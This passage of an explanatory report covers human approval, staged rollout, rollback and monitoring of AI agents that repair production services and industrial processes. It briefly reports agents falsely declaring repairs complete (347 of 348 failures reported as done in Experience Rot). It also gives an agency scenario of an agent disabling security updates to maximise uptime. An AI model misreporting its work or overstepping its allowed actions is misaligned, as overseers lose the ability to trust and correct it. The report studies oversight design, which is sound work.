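| Mean recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

The short list of repairs accounted for more than half of the reduction in harm and adds almost no overhead. The sandbox and gate provided the rest and added an average of 8.2 seconds per action. At the payment company's $1,000 a minute, each trial would cost about $137, compared with $10,000 for a ten-minute wait. However, 35% of actions still went to a person, and the mean recovery time of about a minute is too short to include waking someone up.

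Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but it also increased the share of actions sent to people from 5% to 80% and lowered recovery from 94% to 65%. Recovery was best with the most permissive gate, yet it fell by 14 to 20 points when the researchers removed the gate, which is hard to explain.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that replayed measurements can't reproduce everything that happens in production and that the map of services may be incomplete. If the diagnosis names the wrong service, a harmless-looking repair to that service can pass. The stand-ins imitate each service's measurements without running its code, so they could not have revealed the fault behind Google's June 2025 outage, when a program crashed on blank fields. A simulated minute is also too short to show a cleared cache filling up again.

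### Staged rollout

A staged rollout limits the harm from faults that the sandbox misses. The company applies a change to a small part of the system and continues only if that part keeps working normally. At Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, each team must define in advance which measurements show success, how the rollout will proceed and what to do if it fails.

Cloudflare originally used this process for software but not consistently for settings. In two outages in 2025, a faulty change reached its whole network within seconds, much as Google's quota policy did. The company concluded that it rarely needs such speed. It has since built Snapstone, a tool that by default releases configuration changes gradually, with health monitoring and automatic rollback.

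A small first stage limits the damage but makes rare faults harder to see. Suppose the payment company handles 10,000 payments an hour and sends 1% of them through a new version. If a fault breaks one payment in a thousand, the company has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure in the first hour. For a 95% chance, it would have to wait about 30 hours.

Engineers can split some urgent repairs into stages too. The payment agent could restart one copy of the payment program and check it before restarting the others. It couldn't do this with a database that has only one copy.

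Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic to Microsoft's services and customers' sites, failed twice in October 2025 despite having staged rollouts and health checks. On 9 October, these protections blocked a faulty configuration, but a manual override let it through, causing failures that mainly affected Europe and Africa. Letting a person overrule an automatic check can therefore make a system less safe.

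According to Microsoft, a sequence of configuration changes on 29 October produced incompatible data, but the failure appeared only after a delay, so each stage passed its health checks without anyone overriding them. The data spread worldwide, and the system saved it as the "last known good" configuration, the copy that engineers would use for a rollback. InfoQ (2025) reports that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites.

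A company can guard against this by keeping several older copies and waiting longer before it marks a new one as good. Microsoft says it has finished fixing how configurations spread. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google, however, worry that fixed waiting periods will hold up the growing number of AI-written changes. They want automatic checks that assess a system's health at machine speed. Such checks would shorten the wait for faults that appear at once, but a company would still have to watch for six hours to catch a fault that takes that long to appear.

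### Checking that a repair lasts

Monitoring after a repair has to show that the service has recovered and will stay that way. Fu and colleagues kept simulated customers using each system for three minutes after the agent finished. They also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked that protected data was intact. The best model passed 64.3% of the time.

In 782 failures, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't last through the restart or the next trigger. In 756 failures, some of them among the 782, the agent declared success while the service was still too slow or returning too many errors. The payment company should therefore have an independent monitoring program decide when an incident is over.

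Agents also spoiled repairs that were already correct. In 1,638 attempts, they made every change in the model solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed. When the agent made no further changes, 70% passed, compared with 53% when it did. Harder faults may explain part of this gap, but a company could reasonably block further changes while it monitors a repair that seems to have worked.

### STRATUS and automatic rollback

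If monitoring shows that a repair has made things worse, software can reverse it. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a repair system around the rule that a failed repair must leave the service no worse than before. They measure how bad a failure is with a weighted sum:

Severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

STRATUS records the state of the system, runs a repair of up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity has risen, a separate undo agent restores the recorded state; otherwise, the repair stays. A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the upgrade stays. In another, a bad software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15.

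Since no completed repair can end above its starting severity, a series of repairs can't end above the original level. This proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that every undo is exact. It also covers only the state after each repair. Customers still experience the severity of 30 while the bad version is running, and undoing it doesn't fix payments that failed in those minutes.

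The rule is only as reliable as the severity score. If an agent deleted old payment records and no alert fired, the score would stay the same and STRATUS would not undo the deletion. If the outage was already getting worse by itself, STRATUS might undo a repair that was helping.

The undo relies on Kubernetes, which keeps adjusting the system to match engineers' descriptions of how each component should run. Before each change, STRATUS saves the old description on a stack. To undo a repair, it restores the descriptions in reverse order. If the payment agent had changed the cache limit and then the number of program copies, STRATUS would restore the number of copies first. The undo brings back the settings, but not the contents of the cache or any interrupted payments.

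STRATUS blocks any action it can't undo, such as deleting a whole namespace (a named section of the system and everything in it). When a command would delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to backup storage instead. It also rejects commands that chain several operations, because its rules can't check every combination. The researchers concede that these rules may miss some destructive actions and that a perfect undo isn't always possible, for example when an action affects outside systems.

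They tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated failures, using GPT-4o, a model that is now old.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 69.2% solved | 50.0% solved |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best competing agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of solved problems from three to nine, probably because without it each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of those problems, STRATUS could clear the fault by restarting the failing programs, which wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

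*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) later tested STRATUS on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several of STRATUS's makers worked on the paper. STRATUS ended 78.5% of the failures, slightly more than the general coding agent Claude Code with the same model (75.6%). But when the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS ended only 61.1%, while Claude Code ended 76.3%. The disturbances may have changed the severity score and led STRATUS to misjudge its repairs, though the experiment didn't test this. Such disturbances are common in real systems, so the second comparison is probably the better guide to performance in practice.

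### What a rollback cannot restore

Some failures continue after their cause has gone. Clark and colleagues call these metastable failures. In their example, requests time out and clients resend them until the resent requests alone overload the service. The payment company's checkout page resends slow requests, so restoring the cache limit might not end the slowdown. An engineer might also have to limit incoming traffic until the backlog clears.

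Rolling back a whole service can also remove later fixes (the "Intervening Pull Request Problem"), and this risk grows with time. If the payment company makes eight changes an hour, a rollback after five minutes removes less than one other change on average, but a rollback after five hours removes about forty. Automatic rollback is therefore safest for faults that appear immediately. Slow damage is harder to detect, and reversing it does more harm by the time somebody finds it. GuardedAct's fixed score of 0.90 for configuration rollbacks doesn't reflect this growing risk.

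Effects outside the system are even harder to undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes between reversible actions, actions that can only be compensated for, such as by sending a correction after a mistaken notification, and irreversible actions, such as settling a payment. The compensating action can also fail, and a correction does little for a customer who has already acted on the first message. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit authorisation for any action that cannot be compensated for.

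A rollback can repeat an action that affects outside services. For example, an agent restored to a point before it sent a refund may send the refund again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that prevents this by keeping a separate log of irreversible actions, but somebody has to identify those actions first. None of the recovery systems the paper compares removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached other services.

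Reports from real use are discouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people using recovery features in AI agent products, many of them coding tools. Only 19 described a full recovery. Rollback achieved a full recovery in 15 reports, but some rollbacks destroyed the user's own work along with the agent's. These figures are not failure rates, because most reports came from public bug trackers, where people write mainly when something breaks. The reports do show that an undo button can work as designed and still lose the user's work. None of the 38 products studied could compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems.

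Few companies seem to have tested their recovery plans. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. None of the 19 with agents in production let them take high-risk actions without human involvement, but only four of the 25 had tested an incident involving AI.

### Actions that can move to later review

An action can safely move from prior approval to later review if the company has tested its undo under realistic conditions, the harm from a mistake would appear while software is still watching, and nothing irreversible would happen in the meantime. The payment company might divide its actions like this:

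| Action | Oversight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the cache on a quiet night | Later review | The cache refills by itself, and the database can handle the extra queries |
| Restart one of several copies of the payment program | Later review | The agent can first let the copy finish its payments while the others take new ones |
| Restore the cache limit to yesterday's value | Later review | The old value worked, and the agent can reverse the change without touching later fixes |
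| Roll back the whole service after forty other changes | Prior approval | The rollback might remove a security fix |
| Restart the only database | Prior approval | An undo can't bring back interrupted payments |
| Delete records permanently or email customers | Prior approval | An undo can't recover the data or recall the messages |
| Change the network that engineers use for repairs | Prior approval | A mistake could cut off access to the undo, as at Rogers |

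Database repairs deserve particular caution. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

The company can redesign some actions so that people can review them later. If software keeps deleted records for 48 hours, as Railway now does with storage volumes, an engineer can review the deletion the next morning. The company could also hold an agent's emails for an hour before sending them. Both changes work only if someone reviews the action before the time runs out.

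## What evidence justifies removing an approval step

Suppose the payment company's agent has proposed clearing the cache twenty times, and each time an engineer approved it and payments recovered. The engineers would like to stop getting up to approve it. Removing the approval step for one class of action is called a promotion, and restoring it is called a demotion. Google bases promotions on a large collection of past incidents, while Microsoft suggests watching the agent for a few weeks.

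### Google's test data

Google compares an agent's repairs with the ones that experts confirmed in past incidents. The raw record of an incident is scattered across chat messages, notes and typed commands. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a program, IRM-Analyzer, that assembles these into a timeline of what the engineers suspected, checked and did. The timelines supply test data in three grades:

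- Bronze data has labels that software assigns by rules of thumb.
- Silver data also has labels from software, but Google calibrates their confidence against gold data and sets a minimum quality.
- Gold data has labels that human experts have verified.

Some bronze labels are wrong, so an agent's score against them can differ from the share of its repairs that were correct. For example, if an engineer restarted the payment program and later restored the cache limit, the software might record the restart as the repair, and an agent that proposed a restart would get credit. Google therefore has people review a sample from different kinds of incident.

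To save experts' time, Google collects many gold labels during normal work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests what the exact repair was, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Automation bias could introduce errors into the test data, because a tired engineer might accept a wrong suggestion, which would then become a gold label. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often engineers correct the suggestions.

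Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and fixed rules grade the final repair. The repair must match the reference answer exactly, down to the program and version, so a vague proposal to "roll back" fails. At the payment company, a repair that set the cache limit to eight megabytes instead of restoring it to eight gigabytes would fail.

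Exact matching also marks a good repair as wrong if the engineers chose a different one. This makes the test stricter than necessary, which is the safer error. But the test can also be too lenient. If the engineers had always restarted the payment program and never looked for the missing limit, an agent that copied them would get a perfect score.

An agent must show sustained and statistically significant success against the gold data before it can move from L2 to L3 and act without approval in a well-bounded scenario. Likely scenarios are routine problems such as local capacity shortages. Google doesn't publish the score or the number of cases it requires.

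Removing approval for one scenario at a time works only if the agent's failures are predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that an agent that always fails on the same tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. Suppose two agents each choose the right repair in 80% of incidents. If one handles every full cache correctly and fails only on network faults, the company can remove approval for cache repairs. If the other fails on a random fifth of all incidents, no class of action is ready. Running each past incident several times would show which kind of agent the company has.

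### Microsoft's observation period

Microsoft advises customers to start its Azure SRE Agent in Review mode and watch its recommendations for two to four weeks. If they consistently approve the proposals from a trigger, they can then switch that trigger to Autonomous mode. This method takes little effort and no test data, but it measures which proposals reviewers accepted, and those may not be the ones that worked.

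The mode is set per trigger, so switching after twenty approved cache clearings could also let the agent restart the database without approval. Microsoft separately recommends Review for production incidents, so it is unclear whether the advice to switch applies to them.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), by an engineer in Microsoft's Azure Networking group, describes a stricter procedure. An agent is eligible for promotion only if it stays within set thresholds on five measures for a minimum period: success rate, time to resolution, and the rates of unnecessary or incorrect actions, rollbacks and human overrides. Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood failures by itself, and that fewer than 5% of cases involve an unnecessary repair, none of which customers noticed. Malik gives neither the thresholds nor the number of incidents, so it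 is hard to know how much evidence these percentages are based on.

### What a clean record can prove

If an agent's true error rate is e, the chance that it gets n independent proposals right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Correct proposals, no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Time needed at five a week |
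|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2 weeks |
| 20 | 13.9% | 4 weeks |
| 59 | 5% | 12 weeks |
| 149 | 2% | 30 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 60 weeks |

If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than about 30, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is close to 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication of an operation and might conclude that it never happens.

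At five incidents a week, Microsoft's observation period of two to four weeks yields 10 to 20 proposals. Ten are too few to rule out an agent that is wrong a quarter of the time, and 20 are too few to rule out one that is wrong one time in seven. These figures assume that all five incidents lead to the same kind of repair. If only two a week do, four weeks yield eight proposals, which are too few to rule out an error rate of 31%.

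After ten clean proposals, 25.9% is the highest error rate the agent could plausibly have, not the chance that its next proposal is wrong. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that chance as about 8%, if every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand.

One proposed rule promotes an agent after an unbroken run of approvals and resets the count to zero after each rejection. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time has only about a 5% chance of getting its first 59 proposals right, but if it can keep trying, it will eventually get 59 in a row right, after 392 proposals on average. A company should therefore judge the agent's whole record, not just its latest streak. A single error need not rule out promotion, since one mistake in 300 proposals raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

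Public benchmarks are too small to provide this evidence. The tests of live repair that Fu and colleagues list have between 3 and 90 tasks, and even a perfect score on 90 would leave an upper limit of 3.3% on the failure rate. A company can collect 300 cases much faster by replaying its own past incidents, as Google does, than by waiting 60 weeks for new ones. However, a replay tests only the agent's choice, not how the live system would respond.

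### How much evidence an action needs

The acceptable error rate depends on how much a mistake costs. In the payment company's earlier figures, reviewing an urgent repair costs $10,100 and catches 60% of mistakes, so approval is worthwhile only if the error rate multiplied by the loss from a wrong repair exceeds about $16,800.

If wrongly clearing the cache would cost $50,000, the company should let the agent act once it is confident that the error rate is below 34%, which takes eight proposals without an error. If a wrong repair would cost $1.7 million, the error rate has to be below 1%, which takes about 300 error-free proposals. When a planned change can wait at no cost, approval costs so little that even a $50,000 mistake calls for about 900. Microsoft's few weeks can therefore be enough for an urgent repair where a mistake would cost relatively little, but far too short for other actions.

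This calculation fails for rare disasters. If one restart in a thousand corrupts the payment records, the company would still have a 74% chance of seeing no corruption in 300 restarts. To bring the upper limit down to one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 clean restarts, which would take more than eleven years at five a week. The system would have changed many times by then.

Small error rates also add up. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 0.5% error rate has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions. Because an average can hide how severe failures are, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score. Otherwise, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would score highly.

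For rare, serious errors, the company needs evidence it can gather without waiting for one to happen. It can create the dangerous conditions in a test system, for example by restarting it at peak load with payments half finished. It can also rehearse reversing the action, or restrict the command so that it can't do the damage. If none of this is possible, the approval step should stay. Taneja and Weber bar 13 of their 33 classes of action from promotion, including deployments, permission changes and the deletion of code repositories, because a clean record doesn't make an irreversible action reversible. The Rogers algorithm, which lowered a change's risk rating after earlier phases succeeded, had no such exception for the core network.

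### Repeated cases and careless approvals

The table assumes that the cases are independent. If the agent clears the cache on twenty nights because of the same missing limit, those cases are closer to one test repeated twenty times. Twenty cases with different causes, on quiet and busy days, would be much better evidence.

The table's figures also hold only if somebody notices every error. If the company counts approvals, it records an error only when a reviewer rejects an action. If reviewers catch a share q of the errors, the true upper limit on the error rate is roughly the figure in the table divided by q. With a 60% catch rate, 20 clean approvals leave a limit of 23% instead of 14%. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test, the same 20 approvals would be consistent with an agent that was wrong every time, and even 300 would leave a limit of about 7%.

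Checking outcomes can reveal that a reviewer approved a wrong repair, for example when payments stay slow afterwards. Damage that takes longer to appear needs a later check. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), which describes a design for agents that earn autonomy one skill at a time, also recommends planting errors at intervals. Another option is to have engineers write down their own repair for some incidents before they see the agent's.

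A record of approved actions shows only how an agent performs under supervision. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent's authority should increase only when tests at the new level of authority show recovery and acceptable side effects. Taken strictly, this is circular, because an agent must be allowed to act alone in production before anyone can observe it doing so. A small trial is a way around this. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which safe operation on a small scale supports the next, larger step. The payment company could let its agent clear the cache alone on weekday afternoons, with an engineer watching, before allowing this at night.

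### When a record no longer applies

An agent's record of clearing caches is weak evidence of how safely it would restart databases. Taneja and Weber keep a separate count for each combination of resource and class of action, so a good record on easy work doesn't remove approval for other work. But each count grows slowly, and a rare action may never collect enough cases to justify removing approval.

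A new model version can fail at tasks the old one handled, even if it is better on average, so part of the old version's track record may no longer apply. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied updates to small open-weight models. The older versions had solved between 43 and 125 of a set of programming problems, depending on the model, and each updated version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. No single measure reliably predicted which problems these would be. Updates to larger models may break less, but the payment company couldn't tell from a higher average score whether the new version still handled its cache repairs.

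Changing the agent's instructions can have the same effect. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compared agents with and without libraries of written skills. Over 18 comparisons, agents with the libraries solved 553 tasks that they had failed without them, but failed 324 that they had solved without them. A company that adds a new runbook to its agent should therefore repeat its tests, just as it would for a new model.

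Past success can make an agent perform worse when the surrounding system changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let agents complete a task, silently changed the software tool they had used, and gave them a similar task. In one case, a calendar service renamed its field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The agent had the new definition but still used the old name. The service accepted the request and stored an event with no participants, and the agent reported success.

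When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 23% of tasks, compared with 63% for agents with no experience. Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience failed most tasks, and they reported 347 of the 348 failed tasks as completed. Telling them about the update barely helped. Having them read back the stored result helped, but required more than twice as many model calls.

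The payment company could have the same problem if a software update changed the cache limit's unit from gigabytes to megabytes. An agent that had correctly entered "8" for a year might enter it again and set the limit to eight megabytes.

Old evidence still counts after a change, but for much less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how far a self-driving car's clean record in winter supports a claim about summer. In its example, 1,000 failure-free cases from the old conditions could replace only about 120 from the new ones. The paper assumes 90% confidence that the new conditions are no more dangerous, and it leaves updates to the car's software for later work.

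### When approval should return

An agent should lose autonomy more easily than it gains it. In Weber and Taneja's design, an agent needs both evidence and a person's recorded authorisation to gain autonomy, but loses it automatically if people correct it too often. Malik's system reduces an agent's autonomy for one category of incident if failures in that category pass a threshold, and returns the whole system to only giving advice if failures rise in every category.

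Thresholds like these respond slowly when an action is uncommon. If the agent took an action five times a week and its error rate rose from 1% to 10%, the first error would take about two weeks to appear on average, and it would take several errors to show the new rate clearly. For high-stakes actions, the company should require approval again after one serious error, until somebody can explain the error. The explanation may show that most of the agent's record still counts as evidence. If the agent cleared the cache at the wrong moment during a sale, the company could require approval during sales but not on quiet nights.

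A company knows when it installs a new model, so it can require approval again that day without waiting for an error. Google uses its nightly tests to decide whether new versions of its agents are ready for release. With a similar collection of past incidents, the payment company could retest a new model overnight and then watch fewer live repairs.

The company should also restore approval when the system is in an unusual state, because the record comes mostly from ordinary days. Google's gateway does this for individual requests. Unusual states often coincide with large outages, when engineers are overloaded, so the company should decide beforehand which actions the agent may continue during an outage, which need approval and which it should stop taking.

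### Attention gained and practice lost

The best argument for removing an approval step is that it saves engineers' attention for difficult decisions. In Taneja and Weber's test of a coding agent, letting ordinary commands run unattended would have removed 145 of 170 interruptions. The other 25 all concerned actions that always require approval under their rules. Fewer requests also shorten the queue, so urgent repairs that still need approval get it sooner.

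The main argument against promoting an agent to act without approval is that engineers lose practice on routine incidents, and demoting the agent is useful only if they can still take over. Promotion also weakens the evidence used to justify it, because Google's gold data depends on engineers who know the right repair. Once an agent handles every full cache, there are no new human repairs to compare its work with, and the engineers who check the labels have less experience to draw on.

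The payment company could send a random tenth of the promoted incidents to an engineer, who would choose a repair before seeing the agent's. At five incidents a week, that would be 26 a year. These reviews would give the engineers some practice and add some newly labeled cases to the tests. But even if the agent made no errors in those 26 cases, the upper limit on its error rate would still be about 11%, so the company would also need to keep replaying old incidents.

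## Factories, power grids and critical-infrastructure rules

If an agent enters a wrong cache limit, an engineer can correct it and the service recovers. An engineer can correct a wrong temperature setting in a chemical plant just as quickly, but by then the mixture may have overheated, and the correction won't save the batch or repair the vessel.

Suppose a plant makes resin in a heated vessel. The reaction gives off heat, which cooling water carries away. A small controller reads the temperature several times a second and adjusts the cooling valve to keep the vessel at a target of 150°C. A separate safety system has its own thermometer and valves. If the temperature reaches 180°C, the safety system shuts off the feed and cools the vessel as fast as it can. The plant's AI agent can't move the cooling valve, but it can propose a new target temperature.

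No person could approve the controller's thousands of adjustments an hour, but an operator can approve the target, or a range within which the agent may choose one. The target affects how long operators have to respond to a failure. Suppose that when a cooling pump fails, the temperature rises by 2°C a minute, and the safety system shuts the process down at 180°C. With a target of 150°C, operators have 15 minutes to start a spare pump before the shutdown. The agent proposes 170°C because the reaction runs faster there. On most days this raises output without trouble, but the same pump failure now leaves only five minutes. If reaching an operator takes ten minutes, as the payment company assumed for its engineers, nobody will respond in time. The approval request should therefore show how much response time the new target would take away, as well as how much resin it would add.

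The safety system limits the damage from a bad approval, so the plant loses a batch and some hours of production but not the vessel. This protection depends on the system being independent of both the controller and the agent. If it shared a thermometer with the controller, one broken instrument could make both fail, and if the agent could change the 180°C limit, one bad decision could do the same.

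Physical actions can also injure people who don't appear in the agent's data. A pump may have stopped because a technician is working on it, and an agent that sees only a stopped pump might propose starting it. Plants guard against this by having technicians padlock the power switch before starting work. An operator who knows who is on site provides a second check that the agent could not replace by reasoning better about the same measurements.

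### Where AI advises and where it controls

Engineers describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from the machinery up to the office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI fits in. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a cyber intelligence agency, and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

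| Level | Equipment | In the resin plant | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Thermometer and cooling valve | None directly, but the sensors supply data |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that moves the valve | Small trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The operator's screen | Models spot early signs of a fault and alert the operator |
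| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Stored measurements and production schedules | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Orders and purchasing | Agents and language models improve office work and analyse plant data |

In these examples, AI controls equipment only at Level 1, where the models are small and their makers train them beforehand. At Levels 2 and 3, it alerts or advises a person. CISA and its partners place language models mainly at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

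An agent running on the office network at Level 4 still controls the process if it can write a new target into the resin plant's control system. The agencies therefore prefer designs in which the plant sends data out but gives the AI system no lasting access to its systems. The agent can then send recommendations to an operator but not commands to the controller. The network enforces the approval step, much as the payment company did by keeping the database password from its agent.

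Human approval works only if the plant's owner knows which equipment uses AI. Some makers of industrial devices now build AI into their products, some of which need an internet connection. The agencies advise owners to have suppliers disclose such features in the contract, and to keep control over turning them on and off.

### The guidance of December 2025

The agencies distinguish AI systems that advise from those that act on the process. For systems that advise, they suggest using a plant's existing change management process. Their fictional example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with the aim of cutting downtime by 25%. The main risk is that staff replace equipment too early. In a related example, such a system can only read plant data.

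Thirty days is plenty of time for a person to inspect a generator, so requiring approval has almost no downside. It can also prevent a lot of waste. The agencies urge operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a company has 100 generators and two fail each month. If a model flags both, along with 5% of the healthy ones, about five of its seven warnings are false. If the company replaced every flagged generator without inspecting it, most of the replacements would be unnecessary.

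The agencies warn that when AI acts directly on the process, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where AI does change the control logic, they suggest bringing in a person based on a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor, or a change in the system's state. The resin plant could let its agent choose any target between 145°C and 155°C, and require an operator's approval outside that range. It could also call the operator whenever a second thermometer disagreed with the first by more than 3°C, or whenever the vessel was starting up or shutting down.

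If the AI system fails, the agencies want the process to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators therefore have to keep up their manual skills, and the agencies recommend training them to check AI output against other instruments and their own senses. For example, an operator may be able to hear that a pump is running without relying on the AI system.

The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can give operators plausible but false information. Improvements in language models since December 2025 weaken this argument somewhat. But the agencies also point out that AI decisions are hard to trace and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical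 infrastructure, and a more capable model doesn't automatically solve either problem.

Under the guidance, an agent clearly shouldn't decide whether to raise the resin plant's 180°C shutdown limit. Raising the target from 150°C to 170°C is harder to classify, because it looks like a production decision but cuts the time operators have to respond from 15 minutes to five. The guidance doesn't define a safety decision precisely enough to settle such cases. A cautious plant would treat any change as a safety decision if it reduces the time or margin left before the safety system has to act.

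The document is voluntary guidance and gives no figures for how wide an agent's range should be or how quickly an operator must be able to respond. The agencies also note that current international AI standards mostly concern office and data systems, so a plant owner can't simply look up the figures there.

### Later guidance on AI agents

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and four of the other agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which is specifically about agents built on language models. It covers IT environments and refers readers to the December document for governing AI in operational technology, but its advice on approval still applies to much of what a plant would have to decide.

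The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Agents should not carry out high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, without approval. One of the agencies' scenarios shows why the agent shouldn't decide. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, an agent told to minimise shutdowns at the resin plant might propose raising the shutdown limit.

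For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend both agreement among several AI agents and a person's approval. The agents' agreement is weak evidence if they all rely on the same thermometer. It could even make the operator less careful, because a proposal supported by several agents looks already checked.

The same document advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would leave few high-stakes actions to approve. The agencies probably intend approval as a check on agents that stray beyond their assigned work, since they also want controls that stop agents from moving on to riskier activities by themselves. Cloud companies already let agents repair production services, which goes beyond the low-risk tasks the document recommends. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate again recommended starting with lower-risk uses and keeping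 human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

The agencies recommend that agents stop and call a person when they are uncertain. That is sensible for an agent changing a payment setting, but an agent that stopped adjusting a vessel while its temperature rose would make matters worse. The plant therefore has to define in advance what stopping means. For the resin vessel, it could mean returning control to the conventional controller, with the target back at 150°C, and then calling the operator.

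### Cooling data centres and distilling chemicals

In 2016, Google reported that an AI system had learned to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres. Operators reviewed the recommendations and applied them. By 2018, the system was changing the settings itself. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best combination that met its safety constraints.

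Google's AI system for controlling cooling made 12 decisions an hour. If each one had waited ten minutes for approval, two newer decisions would have been due before the first took effect. Google's operators therefore set the limits instead of approving each change. The AI system discarded options it was unsure about and checked the rest against constraints the operators had written. The local control system then checked each instruction against its own constraints. Operators could take over at any time, which returned the cooling to its ordinary rules. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

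Cooling is well suited to direct AI control because temperatures in a large building change slowly, the ordinary rules are a safe fallback, and operators can reverse most settings before anything overheats. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety.

In 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR announced that AI had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that operators had previously set by hand. The plant adopted the system for regular use the following year. Like Google's system, it was trained for one job and was not a language model. These cases show that direct control by AI can work for a well-understood process, but they are weak evidence for giving the same control to a general-purpose agent.

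### Alarms under an attention budget

A power grid is harder to protect than a single vessel. When a line carries too much current, it heats up and eventually disconnects, which pushes its current onto other lines. Those may overload and disconnect in turn, until whole regions lose power.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which AI agents ran a simulated grid and had to warn an operator before they lost control of it. The researchers, some of them at the French grid operator RTE, expected people to remain in charge of real grids for the foreseeable future. They wanted an assistant that could recognise when it needed help, so that operators wouldn't have to watch it constantly.

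Every five simulated minutes, an agent could disconnect or reconnect lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation, or change how much power the plants produced. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions. The simulation limited how often the agent could act on the same equipment and how many substations it could change at once. An artificial opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. A line that stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnected automatically. The agent failed if any customers lost power.

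The agent needed no approval for its actions. It could raise an alarm and name one of three regions where it expected trouble. To prevent constant alarms, the researchers gave each agent a budget that represented the operator's attention:

- After an alarm, the budget falls by 1.
- After each five-minute step without an alarm, it rises by 1/192, up to a maximum of 3.

An agent could therefore raise at most three alarms in a row, and then had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another. That is far fewer than the roughly six alarms an hour that industrial guidelines accept, but each of the agent's alarms was supposed to start a detailed study of the grid.

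The timing mattered too. Marot and colleagues judged 35 minutes before a failure to be ideal. They ignored alarms in the last ten minutes, because an operator would have no time to work out a response, and those more than an hour ahead, because they were too vague. The published scores for alarms in between fit this formula:

Score = 100 × (1 − ((35 − m) / 25)²) × F

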